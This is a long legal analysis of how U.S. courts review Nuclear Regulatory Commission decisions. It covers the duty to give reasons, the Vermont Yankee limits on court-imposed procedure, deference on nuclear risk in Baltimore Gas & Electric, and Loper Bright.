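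In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court decided how fully an agency must explain a change of policy. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television, but it changed its policy and found that two live awards shows had broken the rules. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Commission had adequately explained the change. An agency must show that it knows it is changing position and that it has good reasons for the new policy, but it need not persuade a court that these reasons are better than those for the old policy. It must give a more detailed explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

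This matters to the NRC because it is rewriting many of its rules. If it relaxes a reporting requirement because it now puts more weight on speed, it can say so and defend that choice. If it relaxes a safety requirement because it now considers a type of accident much less likely than it previously found, it also has to explain why it departed from that finding.

An agency can also give a reason that is adequate on paper but isn't the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court held that a reasonable Secretary could have added the question,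 but it sent the decision back, by five votes to four, because the voting-rights explanation was contrived.

A challenger will rarely win by arguing that an agency's stated reason is a pretext. Courts normally accept the stated reasons and don't investigate officials' private thinking unless there is a strong showing of bad faith. A decision also isn't pretextual just because an official arrived with a policy preference or had further unstated reasons. In the census case, the stated reason did not match the history of the decision at all.

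The Court again considered reasons given after a decision in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the department had ended a programme that protected from deportation some people who had come to the United States as children. Its short memorandum relied on the Attorney General's view that the programme was illegal. After a trial court found this explanation inadequate, a new Secretary wrote a second memorandum that kept the original decision and added policy reasons for it.

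Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a majority of five, explained that an agency in this position can either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision, with new reasons, following whatever procedures that requires. The Secretary had chosen to stand by the old decision, so the Court ignored the new reasons. The original memorandum was inadequate because the agency had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the benefits that came with it, or how far people had come to rely on the programme.

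Justice Kavanaugh objected that the *Chenery* rule applied to reasons lawyers first give in court, whereas these reasons came from the head of the department. This is a reasonable reading of the older cases, but the majority wanted agencies to take responsibility for a decision when they make it, and did not want the reasons to change during a lawsuit. In the flood example, then, the commissioners could not save the licence just by sending the court a memorandum about the platform. They would have to make a new decision that relied on it.

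### How secure is the duty?

Pierce thinks the Supreme Court could weaken the duty to give reasons. Six of its justices emphasise the text of statutes, and it is hard to find the *State Farm* test in the words "arbitrary" and "capricious". When Congress passed the APA in 1946, the Court had last defined those words in 1935. In that decision, it upheld a regulation without any findings, evidence or explanation from the agency, because a lawyer could suggest a plausible justification. Under that approach, the argument about the platform would have been enough to uphold the reactor's licence.

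The 1935 decision is weaker support than it looks. It concerned a constitutional challenge to an Oregon regulation on berry boxes, and by 1946 the Court had decided the first *Chenery* case, which required a federal agency to defend its order on the grounds it gave when it issued the order. Pierce wants the Court to keep the duty. He argues that it stops policy from swinging between extremes whenever the presidency changes hands, and that the courts should extend it to the President, whose decisions the APA does not cover.

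So far the justices have kept the duty. In 2024 they called it important in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which ended courts' deference to agencies' interpretations of statutes. In 2025 they unanimously applied the rules on changes of position in a case about e-cigarettes. Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, warns of the opposite danger, that judges who now decide legal questions for themselves may also start to replace the agency's policy judgments with their own unless they keep the two kinds of review apart.

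### What the NRC has to find

The APA rarely specifies which questions an agency must answer. For reactors, the Atomic Energy Act and the NRC's own rules do so by allowing the agency to issue a permit or licence only if it makes certain findings.

In *Power Reactor Development Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court held that these findings can be less firm for a construction permit than for an operating licence. The company wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, then a largely untried design, on Lake Erie between Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's expert advisers had doubted whether anyone yet knew enough to be sure it could run safely there. The AEC issued the permit anyway and left the unsolved problems for the operating licence stage.

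Justice Brennan's majority opinion accepted this because the AEC would have to decide again once it had a finished design to examine. In practice, a regulator can explain at the construction stage that further testing will answer a question, if it has good grounds to expect so, but it needs the answer by the operating stage.

Justices Douglas and Black dissented. Douglas argued that once a company had spent millions on a plant, the momentum would be on its side. The majority replied that the company was building at its own risk, and that the Court could not assume the AEC would neglect its duty later.

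The NRC's rules on early construction work still deal with this worry. A company can get authorisation to start some work before it has a construction permit, but that work is "entirely at the risk of the applicant", and the NRC must not count the money already spent in the company's favour in the later environmental review. The NRC therefore cannot give the investment as a reason, though the rules may not remove the pressure Douglas had in mind.

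*Calvert Cliffs*, decided ten years later, added environmental findings. The AEC had arranged for an environmental statement to accompany each application, but its hearing boards did not have to consider the statement unless somebody raised an environmental issue. The D.C. Circuit thought this made a mockery of NEPA. The list of findings that the AEC adopted in 1972 required the presiding officer (the official or board in charge of the hearing) to decide whether the agency had complied with NEPA and whether the staff's environmental review was adequate. The officer also had to weigh the conflicting factors independently and determine whether the permit should be issued, given its costs, its benefits and the alternatives.

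In April, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) deleted those environmental findings from its rules, arguing that *Calvert Cliffs* required only equal treatment of environmental and safety issues. In 2007 the NRC had changed another part of its rules, removing a list that included the safety findings. The agency concluded that since the presiding officer no longer had to make any specific safety findings, it could remove the environmental ones too.

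The argument fits the part of *Calvert Cliffs* that compared the two kinds of issue, but it means that the NRC achieved equal treatment by requiring nothing for either. A challenger could also point out that the D.C. Circuit wanted the agency to consider the environment actively at every important stage, without waiting for an opponent to raise it. The mandatory hearing now takes place so early that even a draft environmental statement is unlikely to be ready for discussion.

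The NRC explained the change, as *Fox* requires. It acknowledged where the old findings came from and said why it no longer considered them necessary. It expected that the hearing would no longer delay licences, but said it lacked reliable data to estimate how much time or money this would save.

The NRC must still make the findings its rules require for a construction permit, an early site permit (which approves a location in advance) or a combined licence, and carry out its NEPA review. In a contested hearing, the presiding officer must decide the disputed environmental issues, and that decision becomes the formal record of the NRC's choice under NEPA. If the applicant wants to start work early, the officer must also find that no unresolved safety issue is a good reason to refuse.

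For an application that nobody formally contests, the change means that a presiding officer no longer gives a written second opinion on whether the staff's environmental review was good enough. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner* (2026) reports on a bill in Congress that would go further and abolish the mandatory hearing. A reactor application would then get a hearing only if an opponent asked for one and had a contention admitted.

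## May a court demand more procedure than the statute does?

American courts generally cannot make an agency follow procedures that no statute, regulation or constitutional provision requires. The main authority for this rule is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1978), a case about a reactor in Vermont. Opponents of the NRC's recent changes to its hearings therefore can't simply ask a court to restore the old procedures.

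### The waste from one reactor

In 1967 the Vermont Yankee company got a permit to build a plant in Vernon, a small town on the Connecticut River. Metzger (2005) reports in *The Story of Vermont Yankee* that only one environmental group tried to intervene in the construction hearing, but seven intervened after the company applied for an operating licence. One of the main opponents was the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a new environmental law group.

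Their chief objection concerned the plant's spent fuel. The AEC expected other facilities to reprocess it, separating out the usable plutonium and uranium, and to store the remaining waste permanently. The opponents argued that NEPA required the AEC to consider the environmental effects of reprocessing and storage before it licensed the reactor. The licensing board refused to do so, and in June 1972 the AEC's appeal board upheld that decision because it thought nobody could know which plants would reprocess the fuel over the next forty years, or how.

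Other opponents were raising the same objection elsewhere, so in November 1972 the AEC proposed to settle it by rule. The rule would either leave these effects out of individual licensing cases or add a fixed table of numbers to every reactor's environmental assessment. The numbers would represent the reactor's share of the effects of the fuel cycle, from mining uranium to disposing of the waste.

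For a rule of this kind, the APA required only a public notice, a chance to comment and a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. The AEC also published its staff's study of the fuel cycle beforehand, held an oral hearing on 1 and 2 February 1973, and accepted further written statements for thirty days afterwards. A board of two scientists and a lawyer questioned the witnesses. But the AEC did not let the parties question each other's witnesses (cross-examination) or demand documents and testimony from each other (discovery).

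The AEC had recently allowed cross-examination in a rulemaking on emergency cooling systems, and the hearings had taken more than 100 days. The opponents, however, concluded from that proceeding that only cross-examination and discovery would reveal doubts among the AEC's junior staff that its senior officials did not mention.

The most important witness was Frank Pittman, the head of the AEC's waste management division. The staff study had not discussed how to dispose of the most radioactive waste, so the rule depended mainly on his testimony on that point. Pittman described temporary storage on the surface and a later repository in underground salt beds, but he gave few details of the repository and dismissed public concern about waste as a "bugaboo". The AEC had just abandoned a salt site in Kansas because old drill holes might let radioactive material escape. The board did not press Pittman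 for more detail about the repository, and the table assumed that permanently stored waste would release no radioactivity.

The AEC adopted the table in April 1974. It considered the effects too small to justify reopening licences it had already issued, including Vermont Yankee's. It also defended its procedures, saying that it had excluded no evidence and that the opponents had never explained what they expected to prove by cross-examination.

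### What the appeals court objected to

In July 1976, in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the D.C. Circuit set aside the parts of the rule on reprocessing and waste disposal and sent Vermont Yankee's licence back to the NRC, which had by then replaced the AEC. Chief Judge David Bazelon reasoned that once a series of reactors is running, it is too late to ask whether they should have produced the waste. The NRC could deal with the waste in a general rule, but if the rule was inadequate, it had to deal with it in each licensing case. The plant would produce about 160 pounds of plutonium waste a year, which would need isolating for 250,000 years. The NRC was relying on Pittman's assurances to call the effects insignificant.

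Bazelon accepted that courts should not normally dictate an agency's procedures, but he thought a court could check whether people had had a real opportunity to take part and whether the agency had taken a hard look at the main questions. The NRC could choose its methods, as long as they produced what he called a thorough ventilation of the issues. Metzger quotes a passage suggesting that even the original procedures might be enough if the agency used them in a "more sensitive, deliberate manner".

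Judge Tamm agreed that the record was inadequate but disagreed about the remedy. He thought the NRC should explain and document Pittman's conclusions, which it could do without another hearing.

The judges of the D.C. Circuit had been arguing about this for years. An account published by the D.C. Bar describes the exchange between Bazelon and his colleague Harold Leventhal as "the debate of the decade". Bazelon thought judges were poorly equipped to assess technical evidence, so they should make sure the agency's procedures exposed it to criticism. Leventhal thought judges had no authority to invent procedures and had to learn enough of the science to test the agency's reasoning, however hard that was.

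The decision affected far more than one plant. The NRC stopped licensing reactors until it could revise its study and propose an interim rule.

### Rehnquist's argument

Before the Supreme Court could review the decision, it had to determine what the D.C. Circuit had decided. The company said the lower court had rejected the rule because of the procedures. NRDC said the court had only found the record inadequate, which would have been a much more ordinary ruling. But soon after winning in 1976, NRDC had sent the NRC more than thirteen pages of proposed procedures, including cross-examination, that it said were necessary to comply with the judgment.

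Justice Rehnquist concluded that the D.C. Circuit had objected mainly to the procedures and was wrong to do so. All seven justices who took part joined his opinion. Metzger found in the justices' papers that Justice Brennan had at first wanted to dismiss the case because he read the D.C. Circuit as objecting only to the record.

Rehnquist started from section 553 of the APA, which lists what an agency must do when it makes a rule informally. He held that this list is generally the most a court can require, although an agency may choose to do more. In his view, Congress had settled a long political fight over agency procedure in 1946, and judges should not reopen the settlement.

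NRDC replied that the list was only a minimum. It cited a 1945 Senate report, which said that matters of great importance should receive more elaborate procedures. Rehnquist pointed out that the same passage left the agency to decide how far its public proceedings should go. This is a good answer, because the list can be a minimum for agencies and still be the most that courts may impose. But section 553 doesn't expressly bar courts from adding to the list.

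He also thought the D.C. Circuit's approach would push agencies towards full trials. If judges compared each proceeding with whatever they considered the best procedure, an agency could not predict what they would want. To be safe, it would use trial procedures every time, and informal rulemaking would lose its advantages. Hindsight made this worse, because the AEC had to choose its procedures before anybody testified and the D.C. Circuit judged that choice after reading the transcript.

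Metzger thinks this prediction may have been exaggerated. Even the D.C. Circuit had not asked for full trials in rulemaking, and courts and agencies might eventually have agreed on when some extra procedure was necessary. But the hearings on cooling systems show how much time even partial trial procedures can take.

Rehnquist's last objection, which he considered perhaps the most important, was to Bazelon's assumption that more procedure would produce a better record. An agency making an informal rule doesn't have to rely on a hearing transcript, or hold a hearing at all. It can use written comments, published studies and its staff's knowledge. Whether this material supports the rule is therefore a separate question from how the agency collected it.

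Pittman's testimony helps to show why. Cross-examination might have revealed how little the AEC knew about its future repository, but it could not have supplied the missing engineering. A written study could have supplied it without any cross-examination. Bazelon's concern was still reasonable, because a judge who can't follow the engineering may not notice a gap until an opponent's questions expose it.

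NRDC also argued that NEPA justified extra procedures. Rehnquist rejected this because NEPA requires only the procedures in its text, which don't include cross-examination.

### What the Court left open

One limit on the decision is that the Constitution's guarantee of due process may require more procedure than the statute does when an agency's action affects a very small number of people, each on individual grounds. NRDC did not make a constitutional argument in the Supreme Court, and a general rule about nuclear waste would have given it little basis for one.

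Rehnquist also allowed for "extremely compelling circumstances", which he did not define and said would be extremely rare. Courts might step in, for example, if an agency abandoned a long-settled procedure without any justification, but the Court did not decide that question. NRDC said the AEC had done something like this, and cited three earlier rulemakings that had supposedly included cross-examination. The Court found that three exceptions among many rulemakings did not amount to a settled practice.

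Courts can still enforce any procedure that a statute requires, and Congress has sometimes required more than the APA does. Metzger notes that some statutes entitle people to an oral hearing on a proposed rule and that a few require cross-examination. An agency must also follow its own regulations, which is why the NRC lost the Diablo Canyon case about storage pools.

Most importantly for NRDC, the Supreme Court sent back the question of whether the record supported the rule, and told the D.C. Circuit that it was free to agree with Tamm. NRDC could therefore have lost on cross-examination and still defeated the rule because Pittman's testimony was too thin. The NRC later revised the rule, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the revised version in 1983, as *Vermont Yankee Revisited* (McChesney, 1983) reports.

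### How specific must an objector be?

The same opinion decided a second case, about two reactors that the Consumers Power Company wanted to build in Midland, Michigan. Lawyers usually call it *Aeschliman*, after a local businessman who led one group of opponents.

Another group, Saginaw, submitted 119 environmental objections. It later said that 17 of them raised energy conservation, the possibility that people might use less electricity and make the plant unnecessary. But Saginaw did not attend the hearings on environmental issues, and it told the licensing board that it had no conventional findings of fact to propose. Metzger reports that Saginaw's lawyer said the group was absent because the hearings clashed with the rulemaking on cooling systems.

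The AEC approved the plant. It ruled that opponents who raised such a new subject had to make a showing "sufficient to require reasonable minds to inquire further". The D.C. Circuit thought this demanded too much of them. It held that once a comment had drawn the AEC's attention to an alternative, NEPA required the AEC to make its own preliminary investigation and explain why it went no further, rather than wait for the parties to present their cases.

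The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that an agency can't study every conceivable alternative and that "energy conservation" could mean almost anything that reduces demand. It said that people who intervene must make their position clear to the agency. The Court also judged the AEC by what it knew in 1972, before the oil shortages of 1973 made conservation a prominent issue.

That last point is open to challenge. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978) pointed out that AEC witnesses had repeatedly told Congress that the agency had to consider energy conservation, starting two years before it prepared the Midland statement. The AEC therefore knew about the issue, although this does not excuse Saginaw for offering no evidence.

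The test is fairly easy to meet, and an objector would not have to prove that an idea would work. An objector who wrote only that customers could use less power would probably fail. If the objector added that a similar utility had cut its peak demand by changing its prices, and explained why Consumers Power could do the same, the AEC would have something to investigate. The Environmental Law Reporter notes that the D.C. Circuit had approved the same "reasonable minds" wording, so the two courts disagreed more about how the AEC had applied the test than about the test itself.

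The D.C. Circuit had also objected to a report by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The report mentioned "other problems" with large reactors, which the committee had discussed in earlier reports, and said the company could resolve them during construction. The court wanted the committee to explain these problems in terms a layperson could understand. Rehnquist found nothing in the statutes that let a court order this, and he wrote that undoing years of review for lack of such an explanation "borders on the Kafkaesque". The committee's main job was to give technical advice, its earlier reports were public, and nobody had asked it for a clearer version.

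This limits the duty to give reasons, because a court can't require every supporting document to make sense to the general public.

Consumers Power kept its permit but never ran the reactors. It had spent $4.2 billion when it stopped work in 1984 after a series of construction problems, including a sinking plant.

### Procedures and reasons

After *Vermont Yankee*, a court that finds Pittman's testimony insufficient can rule that the record does not support the NRC's assumption of zero releases, but it can't order the NRC to let opponents cross-examine him. The NRC would then have to do more work, but it could choose what kind, such as commissioning a study, holding another hearing, or replacing the zero with a less confident estimate.

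A court can require an agency to explain its decision well enough for the court to evaluate it, but it can't impose specific procedures that have no basis in the Administrative Procedure Act. The Supreme Court explained this distinction in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990), calling the duty to explain a general procedural requirement "of sorts". The federal agency that insures pensions had ordered a steel company to take back responsibility for its pension plans. An appeals court faulted the agency for not showing the company the material it would rely on or giving it an adequate chance to respond. The Supreme Court reversed because no statute required those steps.

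Metzger doubts that this helps agencies much. A court sends the decision back in either case, and an agency that fears losing will compile an exhaustive record and answer every possible objection. That can slow rulemaking much as the trial procedures that worried Rehnquist would.

The distinction is hardest to apply to the data behind a rule. Suppose the NRC proposes less frequent inspections of certain pipes because a computer model predicts that they will rarely crack, but keeps the model secret until the rule is final. Outside engineers can comment on the proposal, but they can't identify a mistake in the model. Section 553 requires the notice to contain either the "terms or substance" of the proposed rule or a description of the issues, but does not mention data.

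The D.C. Circuit had dealt with this problem in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), where Leventhal's opinion required an agency to disclose the material it relied on. The best argument for this is that a right to comment is of little use to people who can't see that material. But a court that orders disclosure adds a specific step that Congress left out, which looks much like what *Vermont Yankee* forbids. The disclosure requirement is at least narrower than the discovery NRDC wanted, because it covers only material the agency chose to use and doesn't let opponents search the agency's files for evidence of disagreement among its staff.

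The duty to answer comments has a firmer basis. Section 553 requires the agency to consider what people submit and to state the basis of its rule. If an engineer shows that the pipe model ignores a common kind of corrosion, and the NRC does not respond, a court can't easily tell whether the NRC considered the point. The court can ask for an answer without adding a stage to the proceeding. *Vermont Yankee* supports this to some extent. Rehnquist quoted a passage from *Portland Cement* under which an agency's failure to respond matters only if the comment is significant enough, which implies that an agency must respond to some comments.

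### The first reactions

Early commentators disagreed about how much the decision had changed. McGinley, in *Vermont Yankee and the Evolution of Administrative Procedure* (1979), called it a "sweeping denunciation" of how lower courts had treated informal rulemaking. Verkuil, in *Judicial Review of Informal Rulemaking* (1981), found its holding surprisingly limited and thought the decision would become a real turning point only if a second one followed.

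According to Metzger's summary, Richard Stewart feared that the decision endangered the "paper hearing", in which the agency publishes its evidence, takes written criticism and answers it. He also saw an inconsistency in holding judges to the 1946 settlement on procedure when they were already going beyond it on substance, by reviewing agencies' reasoning much more closely than the APA's mild wording suggests.

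Clark Byse supported the decision. He thought courts could still supervise agencies adequately by reviewing the substance of their decisions, while letting agencies choose their own procedures.

Kenneth Culp Davis attacked the Court's account of the APA, arguing that judges had always developed administrative law case by case and that the people who wrote the statute expected this to continue. Section 559 gives him some support, because it preserves additional requirements "otherwise recognized by law". But it is unclear whether that phrase covers requirements that judges invent later.

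Two of the professors later joined the Supreme Court. Antonin Scalia thought that earlier Supreme Court decisions already weighed against the D.C. Circuit's approach. But he questioned the idea of a settlement fixed in 1946, since the courts had changed so much else about judicial review, including who could sue and how early. Stephen Breyer was more concerned about the effect on energy policy. If courts delayed nuclear plants because of the risks of waste, utilities might burn more coal, which has serious risks of its own. He therefore had doubts about strict review of either the procedures or the substance, and viewed Pittman's testimony more favourably than Scalia or Stewart did.

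Breyer is right that delaying a reactor can also cause harm. But his argument does not settle who should compare the risks, and the AEC had not defended its zero estimate by saying that coal was worse.

The Environmental Law Reporter noted that the decision could also help environmentalists, because companies subject to a strict pollution rule would find it harder to challenge the rule by demanding more procedure.

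### Does modern rulemaking law break the rule?

Lower courts kept the paper hearing and went on adding detail to section 553, holding, for example, that an agency's original proposal must adequately foreshadow the final rule. In *Reprocessing Vermont Yankee*, Beermann and Lawson (2007) argue that much of this law violates the 1978 decision. They object to three things that section 553 does not contain: the expanded notice requirements, the limits on private contacts between officials and interested parties during a rulemaking, and the doctrine that disqualifies officials who have already made up their minds.

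Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, made a similar argument in *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008). The Federal Communications Commission had made a rule about sending internet signals over power lines, which can interfere with amateur radio. It released the staff studies it had relied on but blacked out some passages, which the majority held it had to disclose. Kavanaugh agreed because earlier D.C. Circuit decisions bound the panel, but he wrote that the *Portland Cement* doctrine "stands on a shaky legal foundation" (Beck 2023, *Connecticut Yankee in King Rehnquist's Court*).

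The majority replied that it was enforcing the right to comment that section 553 already gives. Judge Tatel added in a separate opinion that if an agency relies on part of a study, a court may need to see the rest to decide whether the agency used it reasonably. This argument ties disclosure to judicial review of the agency's reasons, which *Vermont Yankee* permits. But it is a stronger reason to show the material to the court than to show it to the public before the agency decides.

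Metzger defends the lower courts differently. She finds it implausible that the APA's brief text contains all these requirements, but thinks the old minimum became untenable as agencies made more important rules and the public came to expect more openness. Kovacs (2018) would leave that kind of updating to Congress and wants courts to return to the statute's text and history until Congress amends the APA.

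The Supreme Court has not resolved the dispute over data, but it has repeatedly applied *Vermont Yankee* in other disputes. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Department of Labor had changed its view on whether mortgage loan officers qualified for overtime pay. It made the change without inviting comments, through an interpretive rule, which explains how an agency understands existing law. D.C. Circuit case law required notice and comment before an agency could significantly change a definitive interpretation of its own regulation.

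The justices unanimously rejected this doctrine. The APA exempts interpretive rules from notice and comment, and an agency can amend a rule by the same procedure it must use to issue one, so the lower court had required more than the statute did. Lawyers for the mortgage bankers warned that agencies could now reverse themselves unfairly. Justice Sotomayor answered in her opinion that courts could still review the agency's reasons, and that the *Fox* rules on changes of policy would apply. She also wrote that agencies must respond to significant comments when they use notice and comment.

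Beck notes that Sunstein and Vermeule call *Perez* "Vermont Yankee II". The name fits quite well, although *Perez* did not disturb *Portland Cement*. In 2020 the Court came closer to rejecting one of the doctrines that Beermann and Lawson oppose. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania*, it refused to ask whether agencies had kept an open mind during a rulemaking, because the APA contains no such test.

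The D.C. Circuit's disclosure requirement is therefore less secure than the duty to answer comments. *Visions of Vermont Yankee*, an article in the Stanford Law Review, reports that conservative judges have been especially willing to rely on the 1978 decision in the last ten years. It suggests that this could also soften the most demanding forms of hard-look review, if judges come to see the decision as a reason to respect the authority Congress gave to agencies.

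### When the NRC removes its own procedures

*Vermont Yankee* concerned procedures that the AEC had never promised for its rule. A harder case arises when an agency has used trial procedures for decades and then drops them. The NRC did this in January 2004, when it made most reactor licensing hearings less formal. Parties had to disclose relevant documents but could no longer use most other kinds of discovery. The board normally questioned the witnesses itself and allowed the parties to cross-examine only when that was necessary to develop an adequate record.

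Several public interest groups challenged the new rules in *Citizens Awareness Network v. United States*, which the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, decided later that year. They argued that the Atomic Energy Act requires formal, on-the-record hearings for reactors, and the NRC disputed this.

The court did not need to choose between them, because it found that the new rules met the APA's requirements for formal hearings anyway. The APA gives no general right to discovery and allows only the cross-examination required for a "full and true disclosure of the facts". The NRC assured the judges that its own test for cross-examination meant the same. The court also accepted the agency's explanation that it wanted faster and less burdensome hearings, so the change did not fall within the exception Rehnquist had left open in 1978 for totally unjustified departures from old practice.

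Challengers to the 2026 contested-hearing rule would therefore do better to identify a breach of a statute or a gap in the NRC's explanation than to argue that the old hearings were fairer. They could also look at how licensing boards apply the rules. The First Circuit warned in 2004 that its decision would not protect the NRC's rules from another challenge if the agency failed to allow cross-examination where the APA required it.

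## How far do courts defer on nuclear risk?

In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court left the D.C. Circuit to decide whether the evidence supported the AEC's rule on nuclear waste. The dispute returned to the Supreme Court in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1983), and the NRC won again. One sentence in Justice O'Connor's opinion has since become the main authority for courts to defer to agencies even more than usual on scientific questions.

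### A zero in a table

In 1974 the AEC adopted a table of numbers known as Table S-3. The NRC issued an interim version in 1977 and a final one in 1979. Each version covered one year's operation of a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor, including the land and water used and the radioactivity released.

McChesney reports that the table listed 11 million curies (a unit of radioactivity) of the most dangerous wastes per plant each year. But the table was based on the assumption that all of this waste would stay inside a sealed federal repository, so its long-term effect on the environment was zero for licensing purposes.

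The NRC acknowledged that this was uncertain. When it published the final table, it explained that water might enter the repository through a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging, and carry radioactive material out. It thought this unlikely, partly because salt tends to reseal after some kinds of damage. It called the evidence that a suitable site existed "tentative but favorable".

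The NRC's staff had also tried to quantify the dangers. They estimated that a meteor large enough to damage the repository would hit any given square kilometre once in 50 trillion years. At one possible site in New Mexico, they expected a fault to break through once in 25 billion years. They also modelled how contaminated water would spread if the repository failed, and found the consequences insignificant.

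Elsewhere in the table, the NRC deliberately overestimated the harm by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape during the 6 to 20 years before the repository was sealed. The NRC believed this made up for any optimism about what would happen after sealing. It left the uncertainty out of the table, and it did not let licensing boards weigh that uncertainty because the question was the same for every plant.

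### Why the D.C. Circuit rejected the zero

In 1982 Judge Bazelon, joined by a visiting judge, struck the rule down. If its assumption of zero release was a finding of fact, he reasoned, it was plainly wrong, since the NRC itself admitted that the waste might leak. If it only meant that the NRC had considered the risk once so that the licensing boards didn't have to, it violated NEPA, because the uncertainty could never count against any plant even though the NRC had not found it insignificant or shown that other benefits outweighed it.

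To illustrate his concern, suppose a board finds that a plant's benefits exceed its other costs by $50 million. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the plant's waste will eventually do $100 billion of damage, the expected cost of that damage is $100 million, so the plant's expected costs exceed its benefits. A board that must count the cost of waste damage as zero would still approve the plant.

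Judge Wilkey dissented. He thought the NRC had disclosed the uncertainties and made a reasonable prediction, and he accused his colleagues of appointing themselves the public's protectors against "perceived evils of the nuclear age".

Joel Yellin, a scientist at MIT, defended Bazelon's main point but criticized his analysis. He argued in *Science, Technology, and Administrative Government* that no consistent decision rule gives uncertainty zero weight unless it makes special assumptions about the possible outcomes or people's preferences. But he complained that Bazelon treated uncertainty as a harm in itself without explaining how to convert one into the other. One way is to multiply probability by damage, as in the example above. Yellin doubted that this was right for catastrophes, because people may reasonably want to avoid one large disaster more than many small losses that add up to the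 same amount.

### Justice O'Connor's three reasons

All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. O'Connor agreed with Bazelon that an agency must take every significant environmental risk into account in its decision. She thought the NRC had done this by deciding, for all plants at once, that the uncertainty was too small to change the outcome for any of them. The Court had to determine only whether that conclusion was arbitrary, and she gave three reasons why it wasn't.

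First, the NRC had made the assumption for a limited purpose. Separate proceedings would deal with the repository's site and design. Two commissioners who disliked the assumption had accepted it on this basis. One of them, Victor Gilinsky, said the NRC should openly confront whether to license any reactors, given the waste problem. But he also thought it "naive" to suppose that the waste could be the deciding factor against one plant and not another.

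This argument answers the $50 million example fairly well. Each reactor adds similar waste to the same repository, so if the risk is large enough to matter, it is probably a reason to stop licensing reactors altogether. But somebody then has to decide whether to stop, and the NRC kept issuing licences in the meantime.

The second reason was that the zero was only one entry in a table that overstated the harm in other places. The NRC had overestimated how much fuel a reactor would use, underestimated how well its filters would work, and assumed that all the gases would escape. O'Connor thought a court should not exaggerate the importance of one entry.

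Yellin found this unconvincing. A small amount of gas escaping in the first twenty years is a different kind of harm from plutonium reaching the water supply thousands of years later, and overestimating the first doesn't show how likely the second is. A cautious total can make up for a doubtful entry only if the possible error in that entry is smaller than the overestimate in the others. The staff's modelling suggested that it was, but the table didn't show this.

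O'Connor's third reason was that the NRC was making predictions "within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science". In a famous sentence, she wrote that a court examining this kind of determination, "as opposed to simple findings of fact", must generally be "at its most deferential".

It is debatable whether the case was about the frontiers of science. Elliott (2021), in *Retiring “No Look” Judicial Review in Agency Cases Involving Science*, points out that the dangers of radiation had been well understood for decades. The open question was whether the United States could design and build something that would isolate the waste for thousands of years. It still hasn't done so, largely because of local opposition to the proposed sites. The NRC's geologists could estimate how often faults break through salt but had no special expertise in predicting whether a state would accept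 the waste.

### What "most deferential" allowed

Before giving her three reasons, O'Connor reviewed the NRC's disclosures and found that it had revealed all the substantial risks. The record included more than 1,100 pages of written testimony and 1,200 pages of oral hearings. She applied the ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious test and did not give the NRC permission to ignore a risk or keep quiet about it. Eighteen days later, in *State Farm*, the airbag case, the same Court applied this test and ruled against the agency.

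The challengers had also given the U.S. Supreme Court little reason to examine the prediction closely. The Court noted that no party seriously disputed the prediction that the country would probably find a way to store the waste without leaks. NRDC objected instead to how the NRC had used it. The case therefore does not show what the Court would have done if a geologist had produced evidence that salt repositories usually flood.

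O'Connor let the NRC choose the outcome it thought most likely from uncertain evidence that it had openly described. Her reasoning would not have protected the NRC if it had entered zero without mentioning water, or had refused to answer a study showing that the salt beds leaked. McChesney found it troubling that an agency could treat such large uncertainties only summarily. But she found it hard to fault the Court, because NEPA doesn't specify how much weight an agency must give them.

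### Questions of law

The amount of deference also depends on what the agency was deciding. Suppose the NRC lets an old reactor keep its original backup batteries. A neighbour might raise three objections:

- The NRC took account of the $40 million cost of new batteries, which the Atomic Energy Act does not allow. This is a question of law.
- The NRC underestimated how likely the batteries are to fail in a long blackout, which is a question of fact and prediction.
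- Even if the NRC's estimate is right, a one-in-100,000 chance of a meltdown each year is too high. This is a question of policy, since no experiment can show how much risk people should accept.

The neighbour has the best chance with the first objection. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, the 1987 backfitting case, the D.C. Circuit ruled out cost as a factor in adequate protection. It struck down the NRC's rule even though courts then followed *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that required them to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The NRC knew far more than the judges about reactors, but that expertise didn't help it determine whether Congress had allowed it to trade basic safety against money.

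The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Chief Justice Roberts relied on section 706 of the APA, which requires the reviewing court to decide "all relevant questions of law". Judges may still find an agency's interpretation persuasive, especially if the agency has long held it consistently, but they must reach their own view.

Agencies still decide some of the questions a nuclear statute leaves open. Roberts recognised that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, either by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court then decides where the discretion ends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within it. One of Roberts's examples is the nuclear law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a phrase Congress told the NRC to define.

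Congress did not expressly tell the NRC to define "adequate protection", but "adequate" is about as flexible as "reasonable". When the D.C. Circuit upheld the NRC's rewritten rule in 1989, it let the agency judge adequate protection case by case, without a general definition. A court applying *Loper Bright* would probably still allow this. It would decide for itself whether the NRC may consider the cost of new batteries, but would leave the agency considerable room to decide whether the old ones are safe enough.

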